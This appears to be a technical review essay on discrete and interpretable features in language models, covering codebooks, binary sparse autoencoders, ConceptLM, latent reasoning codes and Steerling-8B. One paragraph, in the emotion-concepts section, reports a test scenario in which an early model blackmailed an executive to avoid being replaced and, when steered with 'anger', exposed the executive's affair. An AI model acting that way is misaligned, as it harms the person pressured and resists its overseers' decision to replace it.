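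Such rough codes can still measure dependence. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues created pairs of hidden states with known mutual information, and the mutual information computed from the codes ranked the pairs correctly at every codebook size they tried. Apart from sampling error, the codes can't share more information than the hidden states do, because processing data cannot add information. A high value is therefore better evidence of dependence than a low value is of independence, since the codes may have lost the relevant information.

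The researchers trained their own models, each about the size of GPT-2 small. On text from an artificial grammar, the mutual information with the tenth token after the next one was about a fifth of that with the next token. In a second task, the model read a list of connections between numbered points and had to write a path from point 1 to point 2. On the shorter paths, the prompt's code contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. The researchers suggest that the model works backwards from the goal, as a person might.

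Each puzzle had two correct paths and false ones that never reached the goal. On short paths that the model solved, the prompt's code shared 7.6 times as much information with the correct path the model did not write as with a false path. On longer paths, the ratio was 1.45. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude that the model keeps track of alternatives. But the result could have a simpler explanation, because the goal in these puzzles is connected only to the last intermediate point of each correct path. A model that only marked the goal's neighbours would hold information about both correct paths without comparing them.

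Ustaomeroglu and colleagues treat their codes as summaries, "not as semantically meaningful entities", and do not intervene on them. Mutual information is symmetric and does not measure causation. The prompt's hidden states and the later states both depend on the same list of connections, so they would share information even if the later layers worked out each step from scratch. To show that the model uses an early plan, one would have to alter the prompt's hidden states to favour the other correct path, leave the list unchanged, and check whether the model then wrote that path.

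## On/off features in sparse autoencoders

A code is either on or off, whereas a feature in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) also has a strength. Rounding the strengths to 0 or 1 destroys information if they mostly record real differences of degree, but it should make features easier to interpret if they mostly encode unrelated information. Researchers can test which is true without retraining the language model, by training SAEs whose features can only be on or off.

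### Points and directions

Tamkin and colleagues distinguish features-as-points from features-as-directions. If features are points, a component either adds a fixed vector or leaves it out. If they are directions, the distance along a direction measures how strong the feature is, or how likely it is to be present.

"Codebook Features" objects to representing features as directions partly because a feature's strength can be ambiguous. If a feature for positive sentiment has a strength of 0.52, the text may be mildly positive, or the network may have only weak evidence that it is positive.

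A single direction can also hold several features. Suppose later weights compute the scores x, 2x − 1 and 5x − 7 from the direction's strength x. The first is highest when x is below 1, the second when x is between 1 and 2, and the third when x is above 2. The network could therefore use low, medium and high values as three unrelated signals. A researcher who labelled the direction from its strongest examples would find only the signal carried by high values.

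The worry about information hidden in weak activations applies less to top-k SAEs, but the strengths of the k active features can still carry a lot of information. With 100,000 features and k = 32, the choice of active features can carry about 414 bits, which is all that on/off features can carry. In a top-k SAE, the strengths can carry another 512 bits at 16 bits per number.

The main argument for directions is that properties such as sentiment and confidence come in degrees. Tamkin and colleagues reply that several codes can represent several degrees. This could work in two ways. If each level has its own code, eight levels need eight codes, and each code could have a label such as "mildly positive". If codes can combine, three codes that add 1, 2 and 4 units of sentiment can represent eight levels, from 0 to 7. But the code that adds 2 units is then on at levels 2, 3, 6 and 7, which no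 simple label describes.

A codebook selects codes by direction alone, so it couldn't represent mild and strong sentiment with two codes that differ only in length. The network would first have to turn the difference in degree into a difference in direction, which it can learn to do only if it is retrained.

SAEs can represent a continuous concept either with a compact group of features that together span it or with many features that each "tile" a small region of it (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*). Graded strengths allow the first arrangement because two features can mix in any proportion. On/off features can represent only a finite set of points, so they mostly have to tile.

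### Evidence for graded features

Some evidence that models represent concepts by degree comes from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the model write stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the hidden states over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions to get a direction. They then varied the dose in a message from a user who had taken Tylenol for back pain, and measured the hidden state along these directions just before the model's reply. According to Anthropic's web summary of the same title (2026), the "afraid" measurement rose as the dose became life-threatening, and the "calm" measurement fell.

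Only the number changed between messages, so the wording can't explain the result. But on/off features could also produce a rising reading, without any graded feature. If eight on/off codes each added a little to "afraid" and switched on at successively higher doses, the reading would rise in eight steps. With only a few doses, nobody could distinguish these steps from a smooth increase.

In one test scenario from the same research, an early version of the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Anthropic reports that adding a moderate amount of the "anger" direction made blackmail more common. With a large amount, the model instead revealed the executive's affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. The amount added thus affected which action the model took, although such large additions may create hidden states that never occur in normal use.

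Some concepts seem to need more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude would be independent parts, and different dog breeds would never be active together.

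Mistral also uses the circle to answer questions like "Two days from Monday is", and it answered 31 of 49 correctly. Engels and colleagues moved its early-layer state to another day's point on the circle and replaced the rest of the state with its average. This changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole state did.

Seven codes could represent these seven points, with vectors that preserve the calendar order, but not anything in between. Engels and colleagues found that the days mostly cluster at the corners of a heptagon, although the phrase "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's state towards Sunday. They took this shift as evidence that the circle can represent time continuously.

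Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, dispute this, mainly from experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved the state by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", moved it about as far as clock times did. Steering the state halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large step along a separate early–late direction changed it by one to two hours. When they moved the state around the circle at an early layer, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between, as one would expect from seven separate states.

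The state did, however, change gradually with uncertainty about the day. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", it stayed close to one day's angle but moved towards the centre as the two days became equally likely. At an even split, it was 21–27% closer to the centre than in sentences that named one day with certainty. The day therefore behaves like a point and certainty like a distance along a direction, so a single Monday code would record the day but not how certain it was. Days of the week are already discrete, so a concept such as colour might behave differently, which Gupta and colleagues leave for future work.

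For concepts that are either present or absent, activation strengths may add little. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, matched SAE features from image models to human labels, such as the shape of a bird's bill. They compared a method that rounds activations to on or off with one that uses their strengths. The features the rounding method selected responded more reliably when an image was edited to add or remove the labelled property. But all the labels were yes-or-no, so tracking degrees had no benefit.

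### Forcing activations to 0 or 1

Klotz and colleagues rounded the activations of SAEs after training them in the usual way. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, removed the activation strengths during training. They trained both SAEs and transcoders on frozen SmolLM2 models with 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters. A transcoder is built like an SAE, but it learns to predict a component's output from its input, for example in an MLP block, rather than to reconstruct the input.

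The binary version computes

ŷ = D · Binarise[TopK(Ex + b)] + m

where x is the input and the rest is as in a top-k SAE, except that Binarise turns positive entries into 1 and everything else into 0. If Ex + b is (2.1, 0.3, −0.5, 1.2) and k = 2, TopK gives (2.1, 0, 0, 1.2) and Binarise gives (1, 0, 0, 1). The output is then the sum of the first and fourth columns of D, plus m. An ordinary top-k SAE would multiply those columns by 2.1 and 1.2.

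Binarise has no useful gradient, so Quirke and colleagues used a straight-through estimator, which uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. Most of their results are for skip-transcoders, which add a linear function of the input, Wx, to the output. The linear term improves the reconstruction, but it is continuous, so graded information can bypass the on/off features.

The equation resembles a codebook layer, which also adds up a few vectors at full strength, but there are several differences:

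| | Built-in codebook | Binary SAE or transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Finetuned with the codes | Frozen |
| Use in normal running | The model computes with the codes | None, except when patched in for a test |
| Selection | Cosine similarity | Inner product plus an offset |
| Vectors for selection and output | The same | Separate |
| Active at each position | Exactly k | At most k |
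| Training target | Next token and reconstruction | Reconstruction |

Unlike a codebook, a binary SAE can use different features for weak and strong versions of the same direction, because it selects features by an inner product that grows with the length of the input, and each feature has its own offset.

Quirke and colleagues also tried a variant called GroupMax, which divides the features into k groups and activates only the largest in each. Each group then works much like a codebook with one active code.

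### Clearer features, but some that fire constantly

Like Ferrao and colleagues with neurons, Quirke and colleagues had a language model explain each feature. The model then used its explanation to sort 50 active examples from 50 inactive ones. In the *detection* test it judged whole passages, and in the *fuzzing* test it judged highlighted tokens. The score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. A perfect score is 1.

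On the 135-million-parameter model, binary skip-transcoders matched or beat continuous ones on the fuzzing test at every layer and value of k. On the larger model, with k = 32, the average scores were:

| Test | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, unweighted | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Detection, unweighted | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by frequency | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, weighted by frequency | 0.702 | 0.670 |

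A judge that called every example active would score 100/150, or 0.667, so the explanations of continuous features were on average barely useful for detection, though some features surely scored higher.

Weak activations help explain the gap. Quirke and colleagues describe a continuous feature that fires on documentation inside Python code when its activation is in the top 70% of its range, but on many other kinds of text when its activation is weaker. A binary feature has no weak activations to lower its score. A high score can still be misleading. One binary feature with perfect scores seemed to detect words about searching, yet it stayed inactive on several instances of "search". The test missed this because it used random inactive passages, which rarely contain the word.

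When Quirke and colleagues patched binary features into the language model, the next-token loss rose more than it did with continuous features. The binary features also explained less of the variance.

Some binary features fired very often. In layer 9 of the smaller model, the most frequent one was active on more than half of all tokens, while no continuous feature was active on more than 10%. These very frequent binary features tended to have low scores.

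An ordinary average hides this problem because it counts each feature once. A frequency-weighted average counts each feature in proportion to how often it fires:

weighted score = Σ pᵢsᵢ / Σ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of tokens on which feature i fires and sᵢ is its score. Suppose 99 features each fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, and one fires on 50% and scores 0.3. The unweighted average is 0.89, but the weighted average is 0.40. The weighted average is closer to what a researcher would find when reading the active features at a random token.

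After weighting, binary features lost their advantage on the smaller model, and continuous features were often slightly ahead. On the larger model, binary features stayed ahead even after weighting, but this result comes from a single training run, compared with three for the smaller model. Quirke and colleagues rely more on the smaller model's results and don't recommend binary features for most purposes.

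The detection test may be unfair to very frequent features. A feature that fires on half of all tokens will fire at least once in almost every 256-token passage, so the test has few inactive examples.

Researchers can't ignore the unreadable features, though. Quirke and colleagues sorted the binary features of one layer into groups by fuzzing score, so that each group fired about equally often, and switched off one group at a time. Nearly all groups had a similar effect on the loss, except for two groups of highly readable features. Quirke and colleagues take this as a sign that readability and causal influence correlate at the extremes.

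### What the features reveal about known concepts

Another test, sparse probing, starts from known concepts. It trains a classifier on a small number of features and measures how well the classifier detects the concept in text. Quirke and colleagues ran it on the smaller model before and after a finetuning step, which trained the transcoders to preserve the language model's predictions:

| Layer | Continuous | Binary | Continuous, finetuned | Binary, finetuned |
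|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

They write that binary features did worse before finetuning and better afterwards, but this doesn't match their numbers. Binary features did worse at layer 0 and better at the other three layers both before and after finetuning, and finetuning changed little. Some of the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. Still, the results suggest that removing feature strengths doesn't generally make concepts harder to find, even though it worsens reconstruction.

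### Whether the ambiguity moves elsewhere

Quirke and colleagues suspect, but can't prove, that the information in weak activations moved into the very frequent features. On this view, some ambiguity is unavoidable, and removing it from one place moves it to another.

They found results that fit the suggestion but did not trace any information from one place to the other. One way to trace it would be to train continuous and binary transcoders on the same layer, then test whether the frequent binary features predict the strengths of the continuous features.

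Frequent features could also have a simpler cause. Suppose a graded quantity is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The best single on/off feature for reconstructing it switches on above 0, so it fires half the time. It reduces the mean squared error from 1/3 to 1/12, so training on reconstruction strongly favours it. Such a feature would be hard to label because passages just above and just below the threshold look alike, but it would still track only one quantity. The difficulty would then come from forcing a graded quantity into one bit, rather than from unrelated meanings sharing a feature. In that case, Quirke and colleagues' proposal to mix binary and continuous features would make sense. It would also suit the weekday results, where the day is discrete and the certainty is graded.

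Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, report that on/off features need not fire constantly. They trained binary autoencoders on Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. They penalized −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of a batch on which feature i is on, instead of fixing k. They also penalized features for switching on and off together. In layer 11 of the smaller model, the binary autoencoder had 5,464 active features, none of them very frequent, while a top-k SAE had 3,417. But the binary autoencoder's average interpretability score was lower, at 0.360 against 0.440.

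They may not have eliminated the problem. Their penalty is about 0.22 for a feature that is on 5% of the time but only 0.14 for one that is on 90%, so it doesn't consistently discourage frequent features. Their measure of activation strength also depends on how unusual a feature's state is. A feature that is nearly always on therefore counts as strongly active mainly when it is off, which could make it look rare.

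The same researchers combined groups of on/off features into graded ones, reading the bits of each group as a binary number. With four bits per group, the reconstruction error fell by 40% and the number of active features dropped from 5,464 to 2,841. Cho and colleagues infer that the on/off version had split continuous attributes into several features and that the graded version merged them again. If so, the on/off version had encoded some of the graded information in additional features, much as Tamkin and colleagues propose for codes. Showing this would require identifying an attribute and the features it was split into.

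These experiments all use frozen models, whose later layers already depend on the graded information. A binary SAE can only move that information to other features or lose it. A model retrained around its codes can also stop computing distinctions it can't pass on, represent different degrees with separate codes, or send graded information around the codebooks, for example through the dense MLP outputs in the attention-only models. In the last case, the codes would be easy to read, but the ambiguity would remain outside them. Freezing the model made codebook models much less accurate, so retraining clearly makes some useful adjustment, but nobody has determined which one.

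Tamkin and colleagues did not report how interpretable the very frequent codes in their one-layer TinyStories model were. A codebook, unlike a binary SAE, must always activate exactly k codes, so some of these codes may activate only to reach that number.

Weighting each code's readability score by how often the code fires would show how much this matters. The firing rates of all the codes in a codebook add up to k, so the weighted score is the average readability of the codes active at a random token. To estimate it, a researcher could pick random tokens and score their active codes. Scoring a random sample of codes would give a different answer, since most codes are rare.

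## ConceptLM: predicting discrete concepts during pretraining

Tamkin and colleagues added codebooks to pretrained models and got worse results when they started from random weights. In *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) instead train a codebook with the rest of the model from the start of pretraining. Their goal is to improve capability rather than interpretability. They argue that predicting one token at a time is too low-level a task to make full use of a large model, so their model, ConceptLM, also predicts a summary of the next four tokens, which they call a concept.

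### From four tokens to one predicted concept

ConceptLM works in five steps:

1. The first part of the model, the encoder, gives each token a hidden state. ConceptLM averages these states over tokens 1 to 4, tokens 5 to 8, and so on. Each average is a concept.
2. It cuts each concept into as many segments as the model has attention heads. In the Pythia model with 160 million parameters, this gives 12 segments of 64 numbers. Each segment has its own codebook of 64 entries, as in the grouped codebooks of Tamkin and colleagues, and a quantizer finds the nearest entry.
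3. A small transformer, the concept module, reads the concepts so far and assigns a weight to every codebook entry for each segment of the next concept.
4. ConceptLM adds up the entries in proportion to their weights and joins the segments to form the predicted concept.
5. It adds the predicted concept to the token states, and the remaining layers, the decoder, predict the next token from the result.

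The prediction for tokens 5 to 8 requires tokens 1 to 4, so it is first available at position 4. ConceptLM adds it at positions 4 to 7, where the model predicts tokens 5 to 8.

Suppose a segment has two numbers, its codebook contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and the concept module gives these entries weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The predicted segment is then (0.6, 0.1), which is not in the codebook.

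In early experiments that placed the concept module before the model's first layer, most inputs mapped to only a few codebook entries. Liu and colleagues fixed this with an idea from SimVQ, which passes all the entries through a shared learned transformation. ConceptLM uses two layers with a ReLU for this transformation instead of SimVQ's single linear layer. Nearly 100% of the entries then stayed in use, even in a test with 1,024 entries per codebook.

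### The three losses

ConceptLM adds up three losses with equal weight:

L = L_NTP + L_NCP + L_VQ

L_NTP is the usual next-token loss. The other two are

L_NCP = ‖ĉ − c‖², averaged over positions

L_VQ = ‖sg[c] − d‖² + β‖c − sg[d]‖²

Here c is the actual concept, ĉ is the predicted one, and d is the version of c built from the nearest codebook entries. As before, sg is the stop-gradient.

L_NCP trains the concept module to predict the continuous average c rather than its quantized version d. The gradient of L_NCP also reaches the encoder, and Liu and colleagues hope this will make the encoder retain information about what comes later.

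L_VQ moves the codebook entries towards the concepts. Liu and colleagues write that it affects only the quantizer, not the hidden states. As printed, however, its second term would pull c towards the codebook, so they presumably stop that gradient elsewhere.

### How much concept prediction helps

Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on 8 billion tokens and Pythia models on 300 billion. For GPT-2, they also trained a parameter-matched baseline with two extra ordinary layers. Another baseline, ContextLM, is an earlier system by some of the same researchers. It also processes groups of tokens but has no concept vocabulary. The table gives average accuracy on nine tests of language understanding and knowledge:

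| Model | Ordinary | Parameter-matched | ContextLM | ConceptLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | 38.0 | 38.4 | 39.1 | 38.9 |
| GPT-2, 355M | 40.6 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 42.3 |
| GPT-2, 774M | 42.8 | 42.8 | 43.9 | 44.0 |
| GPT-2, 1.5B | 43.9 | 43.5 | 45.0 | 45.1 |
| Pythia, 70M | 34.6 | – | 38.2 | 38.2 |
| Pythia, 160M | 40.3 | – | 42.0 | 42.9 |
| Pythia, 410M | 47.5 | – | 48.2 | 48.3 |

(The original table labels the 39.1 as a ConceptLM result, apparently by mistake.)

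ConceptLM beats the parameter-matched GPT-2 models by 0.5 to 1.6 points. It also predicts text better. At 1.5 billion parameters, its perplexity on OpenWebText, its training distribution, is 14.40, against 14.94 for GPT-2, a reduction of about 0.04 in the loss. Tamkin and colleagues' codebooks raised the loss because they restricted what a component could pass on, whereas ConceptLM adds a second source of information and leaves the token states unrestricted.

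The codebook seems to contribute little, since ContextLM has none and scores within 0.2 points of ConceptLM at five of the seven sizes. The largest GPT-2 model was trained on only about five tokens per parameter, and it scores below the ordinary Pythia model with 410 million parameters. The Pythia results have no parameter-matched baseline, so part of their gain may come from the extra layers.

An ablation on the 160-million-parameter Pythia model supports the same conclusion. The nine printed scores average 39.4 with the next-token loss alone and 40.3 with all three losses. But the average varied just as much, from 39.6 to 40.5, when Liu and colleagues kept all three losses and changed only the depth of the concept module. Reducing each codebook from 64 entries to 8 lowered the average by only 0.3 points.

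Liu and colleagues also added concept prediction to Llama-3.1-8B and trained it on another 9.6 billion tokens. The resulting model averaged 47.6 on four benchmarks, 0.4 points above a version with two extra ordinary layers. However, the original Llama model reached 47.5 after the same further training with no new layers. Most of the 0.4-point gap is therefore due to the two ordinary layers lowering the score. Concept prediction had a clearer advantage in training time. It took 71 hours, compared with 80 for the version with ordinary layers, because the concept layers process a quarter as many positions.

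### Scaling to 8.9 billion parameters

*NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (Intern-NCP Team, 2026) describes a much larger successor with 8.9 billion parameters, trained on 5.73 trillion tokens. The model has 16 encoder layers, 8 concept layers and 16 decoder layers, with 32 codebooks of 128 entries each. Learned connections let later layers reuse the states of earlier ones.

The team compared the new model with OLMo-3-7B, an open model trained on the same data. The new model reached OLMo's final loss after 51.3% of the tokens. After the first training stage, its average benchmark score was 49.0, compared with 46.6 for OLMo. After a second stage, the lead shrank to 0.6 points, and the new model did worse than OLMo on some programming tests.

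However, OLMo-3-7B is a smaller model, with 32 layers instead of 40. In runs of 200 billion tokens, the new design approached the loss of an ordinary 40-layer model while using 85% of the computation. Its benefit is therefore reduced computation rather than better predictions from the same number of parameters. In a comparison at the 3-billion scale, where both models had the extra connections and used nearly equal computation, concept prediction lowered the average loss by only 0.01.

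The Intern-NCP Team also took the model from the end of the first training stage and adapted it to new subjects by updating only the codebooks and the layers that assign the weights, 17 million parameters in total. Training this way on mathematics problems raised the average score on two mathematics tests from 30.6 to 34.8. The concept pathway clearly affects the model's output, but we can learn little about the codes from this result, because the codebooks contain only about 0.5 million (32 × 128 × 128) of the 17 million parameters. Nearly all the rest are in the layers that assign the weights.

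### Whether the codes are semantic variables

A discrete semantic variable needs few possible values, a consistent meaning, and a causal effect that matches its label. ConceptLM's codes do not meet the first requirement, because the model never passes on a single chosen codebook entry. The concept module takes continuous averages as input, and the decoder receives continuous token states plus a weighted mixture of entries. The model uses the nearest entry only to compute L_VQ during training, so a trained ConceptLM could run without quantizing anything.

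Training does not push these mixtures towards single entries either. Suppose the actual next segment in the earlier example is (0.6, 0.2). Its nearest entry is (1, 0), and a module that put all its weight on that entry would have a squared error of 0.2. Weights of about 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07 reproduce (0.6, 0.2) almost exactly. So even a module that could predict the next concept perfectly would have a lower error if it mixed entries.

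The codebook limits the range of possible predictions, but mixtures of its entries have almost as many degrees of freedom as an ordinary vector. In the GPT-2 and Pythia models, each segment has 64 numbers and 64 codebook entries. If the mixture weights are positive and add up to 1, as they do in the larger successor, 63 of them can vary independently.

A hard choice would make the pathway discrete, but the codes wouldn't necessarily be abstract. The 160-million-parameter model's codebooks allow twelve choices among 64 entries, which can carry 72 bits. Four tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 carry at most about 62 bits, so the codebooks could give every possible four-token sequence its own combination.

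The word "concept" is especially loose for the GPT-2 models. Their concept module comes before the first transformer layer, so a concept is little more than the average of four token embeddings. The models also start a new group after every fourth token regardless of meaning, even in the middle of a phrase. The successor forms its concepts after 16 layers, where the states probably contain much more information about context.

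Liu and colleagues do not examine what any codebook entry means, either by labeling entries or by switching them on or off. Their appendices cover how often the model uses each entry and how performance depends on the number of entries, the number of segments, the group size and the position of the concept module. A researcher could still collect the text groups nearest to each entry and might find patterns. But any label would describe one block of numbers from an averaged hidden state and would tell us little about the mixture that the decoder receives.

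None of the three losses rewards readable codes, so readability would have to emerge on its own or be rewarded by an added loss. A separate paper, *Interpretable by AI Mother Tongue* (Liu, 2025), added a loss that rewards symbols for matching category labels, but the model's accuracy at classifying news into four categories fell from 51% to 47% after this stage. The paper's results section has unfilled placeholders for the symbols' purity scores, so it provides no usable evidence that the symbols became more readable.

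### Codes that decode into text

In discrete latent reasoning, the model's computation again includes a discrete choice between codes. Language models often solve problems more accurately if they first write out their reasoning, but this takes many tokens. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written reasoning with a few learned codes and trains a decoder to turn the codes back into text.

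To build the codebook, they render written solutions as images, and an image encoder compresses each one into a short series of vectors. They replace each vector with the nearest of 10,000 codes, and the decoder has to reconstruct the written solution from these codes. Unlike ConceptLM's losses, this objective trains the codes to preserve the content of the text.

Chang and colleagues then add the codes to a language model's vocabulary and train the model to generate a series of codes before its answer. The model takes each code as input, just as it would a word, so its later computation depends only on the question and the tokens it has generated, without a continuous side channel like ConceptLM's.

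The method uses much less text than written reasoning but is less accurate. On four sets of arithmetic problems, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters averaged 63.2% with about five codes per problem, 79.3% with about 108 tokens of written reasoning, and 47.8% when it answered directly. Forcing the model to stop after four codes lowered its average by 12.4 points, so the answer seems to depend on the codes.

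The decoded text gives some evidence of what the codes contain. For a problem about two people sharing nine pizzas of ten slices each, the decoder output 10 × 9 = 90 and 90 / 2 = 45. It receives only the codes, not the question, so these numbers must have come from the codes. But it described the 45 as people at a party. In another problem, a lemon tree costs $90 and grows 2,256,855 lemons a year, each worth $1.50. The decoder multiplied 90 by 1.5, which does not help solve the problem, yet the model correctly answered that the tree would pay for itself within a year.

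Chang and colleagues treat such errors as superficial noise around sound reasoning. That is reasonable for a swapped name, but in the lemon example the decoded calculation cannot explain the answer. They show a few examples and do not measure how often the decoded steps are correct. Their final training stage does reward the model when a second language model answers correctly from the decoded text. But the second model is also given the question, so it can reach the right answer even if the text is wrong.

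The decoder also translates a whole series of codes at once, so an individual code need not mean anything by itself. Making the model choose discrete codes doesn't make them readable either. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) trained models to reason in a reserved vocabulary that did not have to decode into text. The models used up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens than written reasoning, with comparable performance. Some reserved tokens became much more common than others, as words do in natural language, but we can't infer from this what any of them means.

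Chang and colleagues could test their codes more directly by changing one code at a time. If replacing a code changed the decoded text from "90 / 2" to "90 / 3", and the model then answered 30 instead of 45, the decoded text would describe a step that the model uses.

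## Interpretable training without a codebook: Steerling-8B and sparse transformers

A codebook makes features discrete, but researchers then have to find out what each code means. Guide Labs, an AI company, instead fixed the meanings before training its language model Steerling-8B. It used a list of over 33,000 named concepts, each of which can be active to any degree between 0 and 1. Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters, about twenty times as many as the largest codebook language model, so it also provides evidence on whether the downsides of built-in interpretability grow with model size.

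*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. It starts with a block of 64 masked tokens, fills in the ones it is most confident about first, and then moves on to the next block. The concepts don't depend on diffusion, since the researchers also added them to smaller models that predict the next token. A concept here is a named topic or style, such as Mediterranean cuisine or sarcasm, whereas in ConceptLM it was an average of token states.

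### Splitting the final hidden state

The concept module sits between the last layer and the matrix that converts hidden states into token scores (logits). It computes an activation for every concept and splits the final hidden state h into three parts:

h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε

The Kᵢ are learned vectors for the 33,732 named concepts, and the kᵢ are their activations. The Uⱼ and uⱼ are the corresponding vectors and activations for 101,196 discovered concepts, whose meanings nobody specified. The residual ε is what the concepts don't reproduce. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 discovered concepts contribute at each position.

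Because the output matrix is linear, the score of a token y splits in the same way:

score(y) = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

where W_y is the row of the matrix for y. Suppose h = (3, 1), and the row for "goal" is (1, 0.5). If a named concept for football contributes (1.8, 0) and a discovered concept contributes (0.8, 0.8), the residual is (0.4, 0.2). The score of "goal" is then 1.8 + 1.2 + 0.5 = 3.5, and just over half of it comes from football.

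This split is exact because ε is defined as the difference between h and the concept parts. One could split any language model's hidden state just as exactly, even with random vectors, so the split is informative only if the residual is small and the activations match their names. In normal use, the three parts add up to h again. The module influenced the rest of the network mainly during training, when Madsen and colleagues randomly dropped some of the residual so that the model would rely on the concepts.

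The module also covers only the last step of the computation, whereas codebooks sit inside every layer. All 32 layers before that step work with ordinary dense vectors. The split might show that an arithmetic concept raised the score of "45", but not how the model calculated 45. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit and don't claim that people can understand the entire model.

### Labelling a trillion tokens

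To train named concepts, the researchers needed text with concept labels. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a language model attach free-form tags to each passage. This produced about 14 million different tags, which they grouped into 80,000 clusters. They removed about 17,000 incoherent clusters, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. They then trained a smaller model to assign the resulting concepts and used it to label about 11 billion passages.

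The labels are fairly loose. A language model rated how well each label fitted its passage on a scale of 1 to 5, where 2 means the concept is tangentially related and 3 means it is moderately present. Concepts derived from the original tags averaged 3.50, but those assigned by the smaller model, which supplied the training labels, averaged 2.94. Human raters gave scores about 0.4 points higher on matched samples.

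In a human evaluation, nine annotators saw only the most distinctive words for each of 100 concepts and judged whether they formed a recognizable idea. They said yes in 55% of their responses and called the concept noisy in 17%. In a second round with 34 concepts, annotators rated how well names fitted the words, giving machine-written names an average of 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other annotators 3.50. The machine-written names therefore describe groups of texts well, but these ratings don't show whether Steerling-8B's activations match the names, which depends on training.

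### Tying the activations to their names

Training adds three losses to the usual prediction loss, all with equal weight:

L = L_LM + L_concept + L_rec + L_indep

L_concept trains the named concepts to match the labels. A label applies to a whole passage, so the loss first combines the activations at the passage's masked tokens into a single probability:

P(concept in passage) = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − kₙ)

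Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.78. One strong activation is enough to make the combined value high, so the model can locate the concept in the passage without being given its position.

L_rec trains the discovered concepts to reproduce what remains of h after subtracting the correct named concepts. L_indep penalizes linear correlation between the named and discovered parts, which discourages them from storing the same information.

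The prediction loss could still push unrelated information into a named concept. For example, the activation for sports might also encode gender, a problem known as concept leakage. To discourage this, Madsen and colleagues replaced the model's predicted activations with the correct labels, at first always and later about half the time. But the finished model has to run without labels, so they phased out the replacement during a final stage of 150 billion tokens, which they call mid-training. By the end, only L_concept still kept the activations matched to their named concepts.

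Steerling-8B's labels are yes-or-no, but its activations are graded, so an activation of 0.5 adds half of the concept's vector. This brings back the ambiguity between degree and confidence that Tamkin and colleagues criticize in features-as-directions. It also means that the features are not discrete variables, which need a small set of possible values. However, the labels encourage each feature to keep one meaning across inputs, and codebook training does not directly encourage this.

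### How much of the output the concepts explain

To measure how much the concepts contribute to a token's score, the researchers ignore the signs of the three parts:

share = (|named| + |discovered|) / (|named| + |discovered| + |residual|)

In the "goal" example, this is 3.0/3.5, or 86%. Steerling-8B averages 87.6% after mid-training and 89.3% after learning to follow instructions.

These percentages are less impressive than they look, because the measure counts named and discovered concepts together. The discovered ones outnumber the named ones three to one and learn to reproduce what the named ones miss, so a high share could come mostly from features without names. Opposite contributions can also cancel. If the named concepts add 5 to a score, the discovered ones subtract 5, and the residual adds 1, the concepts' share is 91%, but the final score is 1, the same as it would be with the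 residual alone.

The model evidently relies on the residual. When Madsen and colleagues removed it from a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, the loss rose and never recovered. Accuracy on HellaSwag, where guessing gives about 25%, levelled off at around 31% instead of 36%. Removing the residual made the concepts' share 100% by construction, but the researchers kept it because the damage was too large. A model with a codebook on every head and MLP block has no such residual to carry what the codes miss, which may be one reason why it loses so much accuracy.

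### Whether the cost grows with size

Madsen and colleagues trained next-token and diffusion models of various sizes, with and without concepts, and compared the best loss at each compute budget. They conclude that the penalty for using concepts is "a small, fixed scaling offset" over three orders of magnitude of compute.

The offset refers to the exponent in the scaling law

best loss ∝ C^α

where C is the compute used in training, measured in arithmetic operations. For next-token models, α is −0.060 without concepts and −0.070 with them, so ten times more compute lowers the loss by about 13% and 15% respectively. For diffusion models, the corresponding reductions are 11% and 15%. The concept models therefore improve faster with compute.

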